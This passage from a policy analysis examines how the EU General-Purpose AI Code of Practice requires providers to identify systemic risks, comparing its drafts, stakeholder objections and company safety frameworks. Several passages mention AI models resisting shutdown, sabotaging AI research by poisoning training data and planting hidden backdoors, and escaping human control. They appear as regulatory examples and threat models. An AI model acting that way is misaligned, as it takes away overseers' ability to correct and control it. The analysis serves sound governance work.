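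Hugging Face wanted a much bigger change. On 13 March, it wrote that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk", although it went on to criticise three of the four. It accepted only cyber offence, which it called the most concrete, with plausible scenarios that developers could measure and act on. Its objections to the others were:

- **CBRN risks:** it quoted a study which found that current language models and biological design tools "do not pose an immediate risk".
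- **Harmful manipulation:** it saw no convincing evidence that more advanced models play a major part in problems such as misinformation on online platforms. It also objected that developers could decide for themselves what "harmful" and "manipulation" mean, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health.
- **Loss of control:** it still regarded the risk as speculative, and complained that the evidence cited by the Chairs came mostly from companies that benefit from making their models look powerful.

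Hugging Face proposed moving these three risks to the optional list, at least until the Code's first review in two years. It argued that without accepted scientific methods, a provider could not prove that it had assessed these risks properly. Large companies could still produce results that looked relevant, while small teams and open developers, who depend on shared research, could not.

The Chairs expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited an estimate that they would cover around 25 models, and argued that compliance would cost only a small fraction of what developers spend on computing to train one. Hugging Face responded to the low numbers by noting that smaller teams were increasingly matching the best models. Its main objection was that the rules required tests nobody had developed, a problem that low compliance costs would not solve.

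But Hugging Face's own evidence on biological risk counts partly against its proposal. The sentence it quoted goes on to call for more work on how future models could increase the danger, and a compulsory assessment is one way to get developers to do that work. The proposal would also worsen the problem Hugging Face raised about manipulation, which was that companies have too much freedom to define the risk. They would have even more freedom if assessing it were optional.

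Industry groups disagreed about the evidence. Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe, in a paper published together with *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, also dismissed loss of control as a theoretical risk. But they contrasted it with catastrophic effects in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, and they did not ask the Chairs to remove those risks. They began their criticism by saying that the Code, "like the AI Act", was not based on scientific evidence, so they were partly objecting to the law itself. Recital 110 of the Act names unintended problems of control alongside harmful bias, so anyone who relies on it to argue that providers must assess the risk of discrimination has to accept that it also supports including loss of control.

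### Can a provider assess manipulation from the model alone?

The eight associations also claimed that providers cannot assess or reduce manipulation at the model level. Microsoft made a more careful version of this argument in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. The paper names no author, but Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the federal economy ministry on 8 April.

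Microsoft asked the Chairs to move harmful manipulation to one of the optional appendices. It argued that the risk was not specific to high-impact capabilities, that it was "especially difficult to measure at the model level", and that the Act already prohibited manipulative AI systems. In their position paper on the second draft, the model providers had made the first two arguments about discrimination, in almost the same words.

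The measurement problem is real, but the associations overstated it. A provider can ask volunteers to discuss a financial decision with its model and compare their choices with those of people who didn't. This would show how persuasive the model can be, but not what happens when another company gives it a friendly personality and a memory of past conversations, and sets it up to keep people talking. Microsoft was right that manipulation often depends on such features.

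A provider still cannot ignore them, because Article 55 covers risks from the use of a model, and most people use a model through a product. eco objected that providers cannot foresee every use, but the Act requires them to consider only reasonably foreseeable effects, and they can easily foresee that a model will be used in a chatbot that builds relationships with its users.

Microsoft used the Chairs' own argument about overlapping laws against them when it pointed to the existing ban on manipulative products. One possible reply, based on CDT Europe's criticism of the other laws, is that such a ban gives a fraudster little reason to stop, while the model's developer may be able to make the model refuse to help.

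The complaint that the entry was too broad applied most strongly to its rule of thumb, which presumed that a model posed the risk unless the provider could rule it out. This rule covered models with no unusual ability to persuade, while the rest of the entry described something closer to an advanced capability. The Chairs could have answered much of the objection by deleting the rule and keeping the rest of the entry.

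The argument about measurement does not always favour a shorter list of compulsory risks. In a passage on documenting training data, Microsoft gave sexual abuse material as an example of content that a provider can identify with more legal clarity at the model level. A developer can search its training data for such images and test whether the model will produce them, without knowing which products will use the model. By that standard, sexual abuse material has a stronger case for being on the compulsory list than manipulation does, although the capability condition would still be an obstacle.

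## How does the final text of July 2025 work?

In the final text, the Chairs kept all four compulsory risks, including harmful manipulation, which Microsoft had asked them to make optional. They did not return discrimination to the compulsory list, despite protests from civil society. The biggest change is that Signatories must now follow a set procedure to look for other risks and describe that procedure to the AI Office. Under the third draft, they considered these risks "as appropriate".

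Measure 2.1 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires Signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways, which *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls a "two-track approach". A Signatory must compile a list of possible risks, analyse them and identify those that are systemic. It must also add four risks that the Chairs specified, whatever its own search finds. Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for every identified risk, but omits the third draft's rules on what each scenario must contain.

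A Signatory goes through both tracks at least once before it places a model on the market. If it concludes that the model's risks are unacceptable, it has to reduce them and start again from identification. It can skip some later work, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is no more dangerous than a comparable one already considered safe, but only if identification has revealed no materially different way for the harm to occur.

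### Compiling a list of possible risks

The Signatory first lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". This is a lower bar than in the third draft, which started from risks that the provider could reasonably foresee its model "will pose" and so let a provider with honest doubts about a risk leave it out. Under the final text, the provider lists the risk and considers those doubts in the analysis that follows.

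The list has to be based on five types of risk, which match the harms named in the Act's definition of systemic risk: harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. While compiling the list, the Signatory has to take into account:

- **Model-independent information**, meaning research and data that are not tied to one model. The provider might gather it from scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts or surveys of people whom models may affect.
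- **Information about its own model and similar models**, including the results of monitoring after release, serious incidents and near misses.
- **Relevant information from official bodies**, namely the AI Office, the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts, and other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose. The Chairs' example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

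The rule on similar models requires a Signatory to look beyond its own record. Suppose a competitor reports that its model almost caused a regional power cut while managing a customer's equipment. Any Signatory with reason to think its own model is materially similar must take the report into account, even if none of its own customers has had such a problem.

The rule on model-independent information is less demanding than it looks. It refers to Measure 3.1, which the Chairs wrote for later analysing risks that a provider has already identified. Measure 3.1 ties the breadth and depth of the search to "the systemic risk", but a provider compiling its first list does not yet know which systemic risks it will find. The methods in Measure 3.1 are also only examples, so a Signatory could rely on a literature review and never speak to anyone outside the company.

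The rule on official information lets the AI Office raise a new risk without waiting for a new version of the Code. If the Office warned, for example, that trading agents built on advanced models could destabilise financial markets, Signatories would have to take the warning into account, but they could still conclude that their own models posed no such risk.

This route is useful because the final chapter contains no procedure for updates. The Chairs again recommended one in a separate statement, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, and added that emergency updates should happen only in "very rare and exceptional cases". Providers can therefore include a new danger in their own search at once, but the Chairs' list of specified risks changes only when someone revises the Code.

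### What Signatories "will draw upon"

Appendix 1.1 also gives examples of risks that fall under the five types. Most were on the third draft's optional list, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, non-discrimination, the environment and democratic processes. The Chairs added public mental health and the concentration of power, and replaced the stability of the financial system with the broader "economic security".

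The heading no longer describes these risks as "for potential consideration". Signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their list, so a provider that never looked at them would break the Code. Under the third draft, the provider could have argued that considering them was not appropriate for its model.

How much a Signatory has to take from the examples is less certain. The text better fits a strict reading, under which a provider must check each example and list every one that could stem from its model and be systemic. The list is meant to cover possible risks before anyone has analysed them, and under a recital, Signatories are to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A looser reading is possible because drawing upon a list does not necessarily mean using every item on it. On that reading, a provider might pick the five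 or six examples that seem closest to its business and ignore the rest.

Even under the stricter reading, a Signatory has no duty to find any of the examples systemic. The appendix lists them as examples of "risks", and the Signatory still has to analyse them and decide which are systemic. That analysis would be pointless if everything on the list automatically counted as systemic. A Signatory could analyse every example in good faith, identify none as systemic and assess only the four specified risks.

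Under Measure 7.3, the provider must send the AI Office a Model Report before release that describes the process it used to identify risks of the five types. Measure 10.1 also requires Signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, so that they can show them to the AI Office on request. Neither measure clearly requires a written reason for every risk the provider rejected. Small and medium-sized companies may put less detail in their Model Reports.

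The AI Office can ask providers of general-purpose models for missing information. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Which of the listed risks are systemic?

Once it has a list, the Signatory analyses "relevant characteristics" of each risk, such as its nature and its sources. For the nature of a risk, Appendix 1.2 separates essential characteristics from contributing ones:

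| Characteristic | Status | Compared with the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | essential | kept |
| Significant impact on the Union market | essential | the third draft referred to large-scale negative effects, without the market |
| Impact can spread at scale across the value chain | essential | added |
| Grows with the model's capabilities, or may emerge at their frontier | contributing | added |
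| Grows with the model's reach | contributing | added |
| Can materialise rapidly | contributing | kept |
| Can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | contributing | kept |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | contributing | kept |
| A few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm | contributing | kept |

The final text separates the essential characteristics of systemic risk from the others. The third draft put them all in a single list and did not make clear which ones were required. Under the final text, a risk that lacks even one essential characteristic is not systemic, however fast or irreversible it is.

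The Chairs did not explain the role of the contributing characteristics. A risk with all three essential characteristics already meets most of the legal definition, so speed or irreversibility is unlikely to be a further requirement. The contributing characteristics probably serve as evidence in doubtful cases. For example, a provider unsure whether a software fault would have a significant impact could reason that a chain reaction makes such an impact more likely.

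The new entry on growing capabilities affects the old dispute over the words "specific to". The Chairs listed growth only as a contributing characteristic, separate from the essential characteristic that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider can therefore argue that getting worse with each generation of models is not enough to make a risk specific to those capabilities.

The Chairs seem to have held the narrower view. In a statement that is not part of the Code, they asked the Commission to make clear that the obligations cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". The request suggests they did not think the legal text had settled the question. Under a recital, Signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the AI Office could still adopt a broader reading.

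The entry on reach is also new, but it does little to address the case that worried the Act's negotiators in March, that of a very widely used model with unremarkable capabilities. Many of that model's risks would grow with its reach but still lack the first essential characteristic.

#### Sources of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 potential sources of systemic risk, two more than the third draft. Several changes concern fundamental rights and reliable information. For example, the appendix now lists the tendency to "hallucinate" alongside tendencies to produce misinformation and to obscure where information comes from. It also now gives disregard for fundamental rights as an example of a model's misalignment with human values.

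One new entry covers "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". It doesn't help much with testing, because it describes a result, not the ability that produces it. The provider must first work out which right might be at stake and what the model would have to do to infringe it, whereas the entry on tool use already specifies what to examine.

The sources of systemic risk are also in some tension with the essential characteristics. The appendix treats propensities such as bias and unreliability as possible sources in their own right, but a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider would have to connect a risk that comes mainly from such a propensity to what the most advanced models can do.

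#### The decision itself

In the last step on this track, the Signatory identifies the systemic risks "based on" its analysis, with no score or numerical threshold. Under a recital, Signatories who are in doubt about Appendix 1 should interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk. The final text therefore uses probability only as an aid to interpretation.

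The Chairs also kept the recital on the precautionary principle, which refers to trends in adoption and research. For example, a company that expects hospitals to use its model widely next year should not judge the risk by the few that use it today.

### The four specified risks

The second track requires no prior analysis. Signatories "will identify" the four risks in Appendix 1.4, so a provider cannot drop one by arguing that it does not meet the definition. The Chairs wrote that they based the four on the same types, characteristics and sources that Signatories use, and considered international approaches, but they did not show how each risk met these criteria.

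| Specified risk | Core of the final definition | Main changes from the third draft |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | now covers the release and distribution of weapons, and related materials as well as weapons |
| Loss of control | people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | no longer refers to large-scale threats as a result; treats autonomous AI development only as a possible cause |
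| Cyber offence | enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems | adds lower barriers for attackers and greater impact as the main ways a model contributes |
| Harmful manipulation | enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | drops the rule of thumb; adds beliefs and democratic processes |

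The entries on CBRN risks, cyber offence and manipulation each continue with the words "This includes". The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a Signatory must cover what follows and may need to cover more.

In the final text, the entries for both weapons and cyberattacks cover models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can achieve. The third draft counted automated vulnerability discovery as part of the cyber risk, but the final text lists it as one example of how a model might help attackers. This is a better description, since defenders also have to find vulnerabilities before they can fix them. A provider now has to ask how much its model helps attackers beyond what they could already do.

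#### Manipulation

The Chairs removed the rule of thumb under which almost any capable language model would have posed the risk, and simplified what a provider has to look for. The March definition required a changed decision and significant large-scale harm, actual or likely. The July definition covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, and scale depends on the size of the population targeted or the importance of the decision-makers targeted.

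A campaign that convinces millions of voters that polling stations have closed early would therefore fit the entry, even if nobody could show how many of them stayed at home. The entry again mentions democratic processes, which the third draft had moved to the optional list, and it adds fundamental rights. It includes both as things that such capabilities "could undermine", so harm to them is a possible consequence of manipulation. A threat to democracy or a fundamental right that involves no manipulation is still left to the provider's own search for risks.

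The new wording is narrower in other ways. The word "strategic" probably excludes a model that misleads people by accident. The March text expressly covered a model's own propensity to manipulate, whereas the July entry focuses on what the model enables. It no longer lists large-scale fraud as an example, although fraud aimed at a whole population could still qualify.

#### Loss of control

The third draft described loss of control as an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that might lead to large-scale threats or other systemic risks. In the final text, losing reliable control is a risk in itself, so a provider that finds its model resisting shutdown cannot justify leaving this out of the assessment by arguing that no disaster would follow.

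The July entry, however, covers automated AI research less well than the March entry did. The March entry expressly covered research that could unpredictably produce dangerous successors. The July entry mentions "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as something from which a loss of control may emerge. That definition is a weaker fit for a case where a company's models rapidly build a far more capable successor but its staff can still direct them and shut them down. The ability to automate AI research is still on the list of sources, so the provider may have to consider it under another risk.

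The third draft also listed deliberate modifications and attempts to bypass safeguards as causes. The final entry omits both, but it introduces its list of causes with "may" and does not rule them out.

### Risk tiers and other criteria

After identification, most duties are the same for every systemic risk, whichever track it came from. The provider has to develop scenarios, evaluate the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The remaining difference is in Measure 4.1, which covers how the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable.

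For each identified risk, the Signatory defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives an example of a tier, which a model would reach if it could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts.

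A Signatory may use criteria other than tiers only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the four specified risks. The exception makes sense because Signatories must define tiers by capabilities and may add propensities only as a supplement. Bias can get worse without the model becoming more capable, so capability tiers would track it poorly. A provider must still define tiers for CBRN risks, even if its model has almost no capability in chemistry.

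A provider that uses risk tiers must also describe in its Safety and Security Framework the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate there when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. If it uses another criterion for a risk to privacy, it does not have to give the AI Office this estimate, so the regulator would have less warning that the risk was about to grow.

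Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory may proceed with a model only if it has judged all the identified systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin, whether or not they have tiers. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. CDT Europe had feared that risks to fundamental rights would escape such a limit because the third draft did not require tiers for them. The final text applies the limit to any fundamental rights risk that the Signatory has identified as systemic.

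### How analysts and participants judged the rules

According to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, providers "must always assess" four risks and are "expected to identify" other systemic risks. CSET considered the chapter much more rigorous than existing practice, citing a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly called the four risks a "mandatory floor".

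Participants disagreed about how well the final text dealt with fundamental rights. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, ALLAI, which had contributed to the safety chapter, welcomed the end of the "problematic distinction" between selected and other risks, and concluded that the Code no longer treated fundamental rights as secondary. The human rights organisation WITNESS also saw a clearer and more comprehensive approach to systemic risk. But in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it thought that the drafters had put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests on fundamental rights.

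ALLAI's conclusion is only partly right. Every provider now has to look for risks to fundamental rights, and the heading that made them sound optional is gone. But the distinction remains under another name, because a provider has to assess the four specified risks in every case and the others only if its own analysis finds them systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) more accurately describes Appendix 1 as a compromise between those who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and those who wanted equal attention to harms such as violations of fundamental rights. It adds that the compulsory list makes "almost no reference to fundamental rights" outside the entry on manipulation.

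The two tracks are easy to confuse. Shortly before the AI Office's enforcement powers were due to take effect, Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) listed the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The list omits CBRN risks, which every Signatory must assess, and includes threats to fundamental rights without stating that a provider must address them only if it first finds them to be systemic.

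Several critics were more worried about the freedom companies have after they identify a risk. ALLAI objected to the idea of an "acceptable" systemic risk, and especially to letting commercial providers decide what is acceptable. It wanted providers at least to show what public benefit justified releasing a risky model. CSET also noted that providers set their own limits, but thought that setting them in advance gave some protection, because a company cannot then quietly relax its standards just before a release. That protection is limited because a provider may update its Framework, although it has to explain each change and give the AI Office the new version.

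ALLAI thought the Code relied heavily on existing company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This is compatible with CSET's view that the chapter goes far beyond current practice, because the Chairs borrowed the form of those policies, with tiers and safeguards, but asked for more thorough work than many companies were doing. CSET mainly regretted that outsiders would see little of this work, since Signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

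Andrews reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators, said they had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final draft. But Benifei also joined other members of the European Parliament in a letter alleging that last-minute changes had weakened the provisions on risk assessment and mitigation and cut public transparency. They complained that Parliament was not consulted, while most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

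Industry complained mostly about other parts of the chapter. In *AI Act* (2025), the technology lobby group CCIA Europe acknowledged that the Chairs had streamlined the safety measures, but still found them "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and beyond the agreed scope of the Act. It gave the requirement for external evaluations as its example and did not mention the lists of risks.

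## What difference did the changes make to what a provider must assess?

Suppose a large company is about to release a model in the EU. The model handles both text and images and is among the most capable in the world. Several makers of recruitment software plan to build on it. The company's engineers already use it to write training code and run experiments, and it can produce realistic pictures of people. Would each of the four texts, if in force and signed by the company, have required it to assess discrimination in hiring, automated AI research and child sexual abuse material?

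The company's duty changed most for discrimination. It had to assess this risk under the first two drafts, but under the final text it can leave it out if it concludes that the risk is not systemic. It had to assess automated AI research in some form under every version. Of the three risks, its duty grew only for sexual abuse material, which the company could ignore under the first draft.

| Text | Discrimination in recruitment | Automated AI research | Child sexual abuse material |
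|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Must include: "will treat" as systemic | Must include as a separate risk: "will treat" | May ignore: "may identify" further risks |
| Second draft | Must include: "commit to treating" | Must include under loss of human oversight: "commit to treating" | Unclear: "commit to considering" in one clause, "invited to draw from" in another |
| Third draft | Must consider "as appropriate"; "shall additionally select" if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Must include under loss of control: "shall select" | Must consider "as appropriate"; "shall additionally select" on the same two conditions |
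| Final text | Must consider: "will draw upon"; "will identify" if its analysis finds the risk systemic | Must include as a possible cause of loss of control: "will identify" | Must consider: "will draw upon"; "will identify" if its analysis finds the risk systemic |

The last row takes the stricter reading of "will draw upon", under which the company checks every example in the appendix.

### Discrimination in recruitment

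The company could not have called discrimination irrelevant to its model under the first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, because it knows about the recruitment products. Sub-Measure 10.5 of that draft required tests in AI systems like those in which people would foreseeably use the model. The company would have had to build or borrow something like a recruitment tool, run job applications through it and look for illegal differences in treatment. If the model reached a level of risk that the company had called intolerable, the company could still have gone ahead by improving its safeguards or presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

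The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the duty and would also have required a provider to estimate when one of its models would reach each tier of risk that none had yet reached. Such forecasts make more sense for hacking ability, which tends to rise as models become more capable, than for bias, which a change in the training data can create or reduce at any time.

Under the third draft, whether the company had to assess discrimination depended almost entirely on whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, since biased hiring was easy to foresee. If the company decided that the risk was not specific to them, it would record its selection of risks in the Model Report and do no further work on discrimination as a separate risk. In practice, the shorter compulsory list that CDT objected to could let a company replace months of testing with one legal judgement.

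Under the final text, the company can still reach the same result, but it must first list discrimination as a possible risk, analyse it and reject it for lacking an essential characteristic. Another company with an almost identical model might keep the risk, arguing that employers leave hiring decisions only to very capable models, and neither company would clearly be breaking the Code.

Rejecting the risk also affects people outside the company. Under Measure 3.5 of the final chapter, a Signatory gives outside evaluators free access to its model for each systemic risk it has identified, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The evaluators get the most capable version on the market, a version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. If the company has rejected discrimination as a systemic risk, researchers who study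 hiring bias have no claim to this access for their work.

The company may have to reconsider the risk later. If its model leads employers to break EU equality law by turning away applicants of a certain ethnicity, the company has to report this serious incident to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. It must also take the incident into account when it next compiles its list of risks. But it could reject the risk a second time, because the incident shows only that the harm is real, not that it is specific to the most capable models.

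### Automated AI research

All four texts require providers to consider automated AI research, but they differ on which dangers providers must assess. One danger is that the model sabotages the systems it helps to build. Another is that the model works as intended and doubles the speed of the engineers' research, so that much more capable models arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Sabotage is the easier case, because it falls under loss of control in every version. In an explanatory box, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* uses sabotage as an example of an unacceptable tier. A model would reach that tier if it poisoned the training data of future models and put hidden backdoors into the code that runs them.

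Faster research under full human control is harder to classify under the later texts, which moved away from the first draft's focus on the pace of research itself. Under the final text, a provider can argue that faster research is not a loss-of-control risk as long as its engineers can direct the model and shut it down.

The provider would then have to consider faster research in its own search for other risks, and would struggle to dismiss it. A risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, which makes discrimination easy to leave out. Faster research seems to meet this condition even on the narrow reading, because only highly capable models can do much of a researcher's work. A sudden jump in what models can do would probably have a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact could spread across the value chain once the company sold the new models to other firms. A company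 that pulled far ahead of its rivals might also create a risk from "concentration of power", one of the examples in the final appendix.

A provider can also assess research in detail without giving it a separate place on the list. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy by a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the third draft and gives automated research its own tier under loss of control. A model would reach this tier in either of two ways:

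- It roughly doubles the rate of growth in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.
- It can in effect replace entry-level machine learning researchers at a fraction of the cost.

Before using such a model internally, the company would have to make a safety case, a reasoned argument backed by evidence, that the model would not sabotage the company or speed up AI progress unsafely. A governance board and an outside organisation would both have to approve it. The sample also proposes surveying employees about how much AI has increased their productivity, which would help reveal an acceleration that tests of the model alone might miss.

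Timing matters more here than for the other two risks, because the company uses the model for research before selling it. The second draft required an assessment before deployment inside the company as well as outside it. The final text sets only one fixed deadline for the first full assessment, which is the model's release on the market. Until then, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute or a wider group of users. The company must also judge the risks of its own use of the model acceptable, but before release it might base that judgement on the lighter tests.

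The AI Office should still learn about the practice, because the Model Report has to describe how the company has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report also has to outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. These duties apply even if the company does not identify faster research as a systemic risk, although the AI Office may not receive the information until the model is on sale.

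### Child sexual abuse material

Under the first draft, the company could have released its model without assessing this risk, and under the second it could have argued that it did not have to consider the risk. But the second draft's transparency section, which covered general-purpose models more widely, required providers to document for the AI Office the methods, "if any", they used to address sexual abuse material in their training data. A provider without such methods could report that it had none. This information would have helped the AI Office understand what the model had learned from, but would not have shown what it could produce.

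Under the third draft and the final text, the company can reject this risk for the same reason it can reject discrimination, which is that weaker models can cause the harm too. Rejecting it would be harder if the company's model added a new danger, such as letting one offender deceive and blackmail many children at once. The company might then identify that danger as systemic but leave out image generation.

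The company will probably try to block such images anyway, because making and distributing them is a crime. The Code has more effect on the evidence the company must produce. If the company identifies the risk, its safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them, and it must describe their limitations in the Model Report. If it rejects the risk, it has no such duty for these safeguards, and the AI Office may have to ask whether they work.

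### What follows if the company includes a risk

| Text | What the company must explain about its choice | Main work on an included risk | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | The relevant risks, but no reasons for leaving others out | Pathways to harm, severity tiers, tests and safeguards | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
| Second draft | Its decisions and procedures for identifying risks, in its Framework | Tiers for every risk, forecasts, tests, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards | Framework and model reports, with redactions |
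| Third draft | Its selection of risks, in the Model Report | At least one scenario, an estimate of the risk and a test of acceptability; tiers only for the four compulsory risks | Framework and model reports or similar documents, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Final text | Its process, in the Model Report; key decisions on request | Scenarios, tests, an estimate of probability and severity, monitoring and a test of acceptability; tiers unless unsuitable | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

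Under the final text, if the company identifies discrimination as a risk, it must send the AI Office all test results that help explain the risk, along with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official could then read some of the job applications, see how the model ranked them and judge whether the test was realistic. The company doesn't have to send any of this for a risk it has rejected, unless the same tests also matter for another risk.

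Providers must also keep assessing risks after release. The first two drafts required a new assessment at least every six months. The Chairs removed this fixed cycle from the third draft to avoid unnecessary work. Under the final text, a Signatory updates the Model Report every six months if the model is among the Signatory's most capable on the market. It can skip the update if, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

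This gives a company a financial reason to read "specific to" narrowly. If it includes discrimination, it has to pay for tests, monitoring and outside access, and it may have to delay the release if the results are bad. It can avoid all of this by leaving discrimination out, and would then only have to defend its legal argument, which the AI Office may never challenge.

### Which risks do companies' own frameworks cover?

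Many of the largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the risks they watch for and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced AI, compared eight companies' frameworks with the Code. It found no public framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

By 30 July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the Code, while Meta had refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the risk identification rules.

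| Company and framework | Signed the safety chapter? | Risks covered | Process for finding new kinds of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research; cyber operations under evaluation | None specified before release, though the company runs adversarial tests and bug bounties |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement; more research on long-range autonomy and on nuclear and radiological threats | Adversarial tests and bug bounties |
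| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, through Google | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation and machine learning research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | A promise to keep assessing whether other areas could cause severe harm |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Malicious use and loss of control | None specified |
| Meta, July 2025 | No | Cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with experts, followed by new assessments where needed |

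In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, none of the frameworks lists discrimination, privacy or sexual abuse material as a risk. Automated AI research is the only subject outside the Code's four risks that regularly has its own heading. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat it as a separate category, as the Code's first draft did, so later merging it into loss of control may have made little difference to what these companies test.

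Some frameworks do not cover all four specified risks. Anthropic considered including highly persuasive AI in its commitments but concluded, after consulting experts, that it was "not yet sufficiently understood". OpenAI's list does not mention manipulation either. As Signatories of the final text, both companies must assess manipulation whether or not they think it is understood well enough.

Companies' definitions of severe harm also help explain why other risks are missing. OpenAI's threshold is the death of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and xAI defines catastrophic misuse by expected deaths and economic losses. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would not kill anyone and might cause far less economic damage. The same is true of a model that generated sexual abuse material, however seriously it harmed the victims. A company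 that used such a threshold to identify risks under the Code would exclude these risks before considering high-impact capabilities. The final text sets no minimum number of deaths, so the company would need another reason to exclude them.

The frameworks contain little about finding new kinds of risk. Adversarial tests and bug bounties, in which companies pay people to report flaws, can reveal unexpected ways to misuse a model, but testers mostly find what they were asked to look for. A bug bounty for cybersecurity flaws is unlikely to uncover bias in recruitment, which may show only when someone compares thousands of ordinary decisions. Google DeepMind promised to look for other areas of severe harm, but the Future of Life Institute found no formal method behind the company's choice of its existing areas.

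Meta, the only company in the table that had refused to sign, had the most explicit procedure for identifying new risks. It would hold workshops with experts to identify new catastrophic outcomes or ways of causing them, and design assessments for any it found. But it would include a risk only if it was plausible, catastrophic, irreparable and "net new". The last condition resembles the narrow reading of "specific to" and would probably exclude ordinary hiring bias.

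This comparison is limited evidence of how Signatories apply the final text. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks were older than the Code, so they cannot show how either company responded to it. Google DeepMind's and xAI's came afterwards and are more informative. Google DeepMind's was the newest of the five and the only one that listed harmful manipulation by name. This is consistent with the Code having influenced it, but there could be other causes. Companies can also revise their frameworks at any time, so the gaps that existed in November 2025 may since have closed.

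A company can also record its search for risks outside its framework. Under the final text, the framework needs only a high-level description of the company's processes, and the results for each model belong in the Model Report. A company might therefore publish a short policy about catastrophic risks and send the AI Office a much longer list of risks. The public documents show that these companies had not adopted the Code's full search process as their published policy by late 2025, but this does not mean that any Signatory had broken the Code.

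### How a framework written for the Code might look

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives a better idea of what the final text might change. METR's sample policy for the third draft covered only the four compulsory risks. In August 2025, METR rewrote it to fit the finished Code. The new version adds a review of the Code's five broad types of risk, from which the company selects further risks using criteria such as whether they stem from the model's advanced capabilities.

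The sample still leaves a company a lot of freedom. The August version gives five examples of risks to review, including risks to freedom of expression and economic security, but omits discrimination and sexual abuse material, which the Code's appendix names. METR's November revision removed the examples from this passage, leaving only the five broad types of risk. A company that copied either version would satisfy the stricter reading of "will draw upon" only if it checked the Code's full list elsewhere.

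METR's sample went further on explanations than the Code clearly requires. In the August version, the company promises to describe in its model cards (documents about individual models) which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. If companies published such explanations, a recruitment firm could check whether a developer had considered hiring bias before the firm built a product on the model. METR warned that the sample might not fully comply with the Code, and the sample shows one organisation's interpretation, not what companies do.

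### What outsiders cannot see

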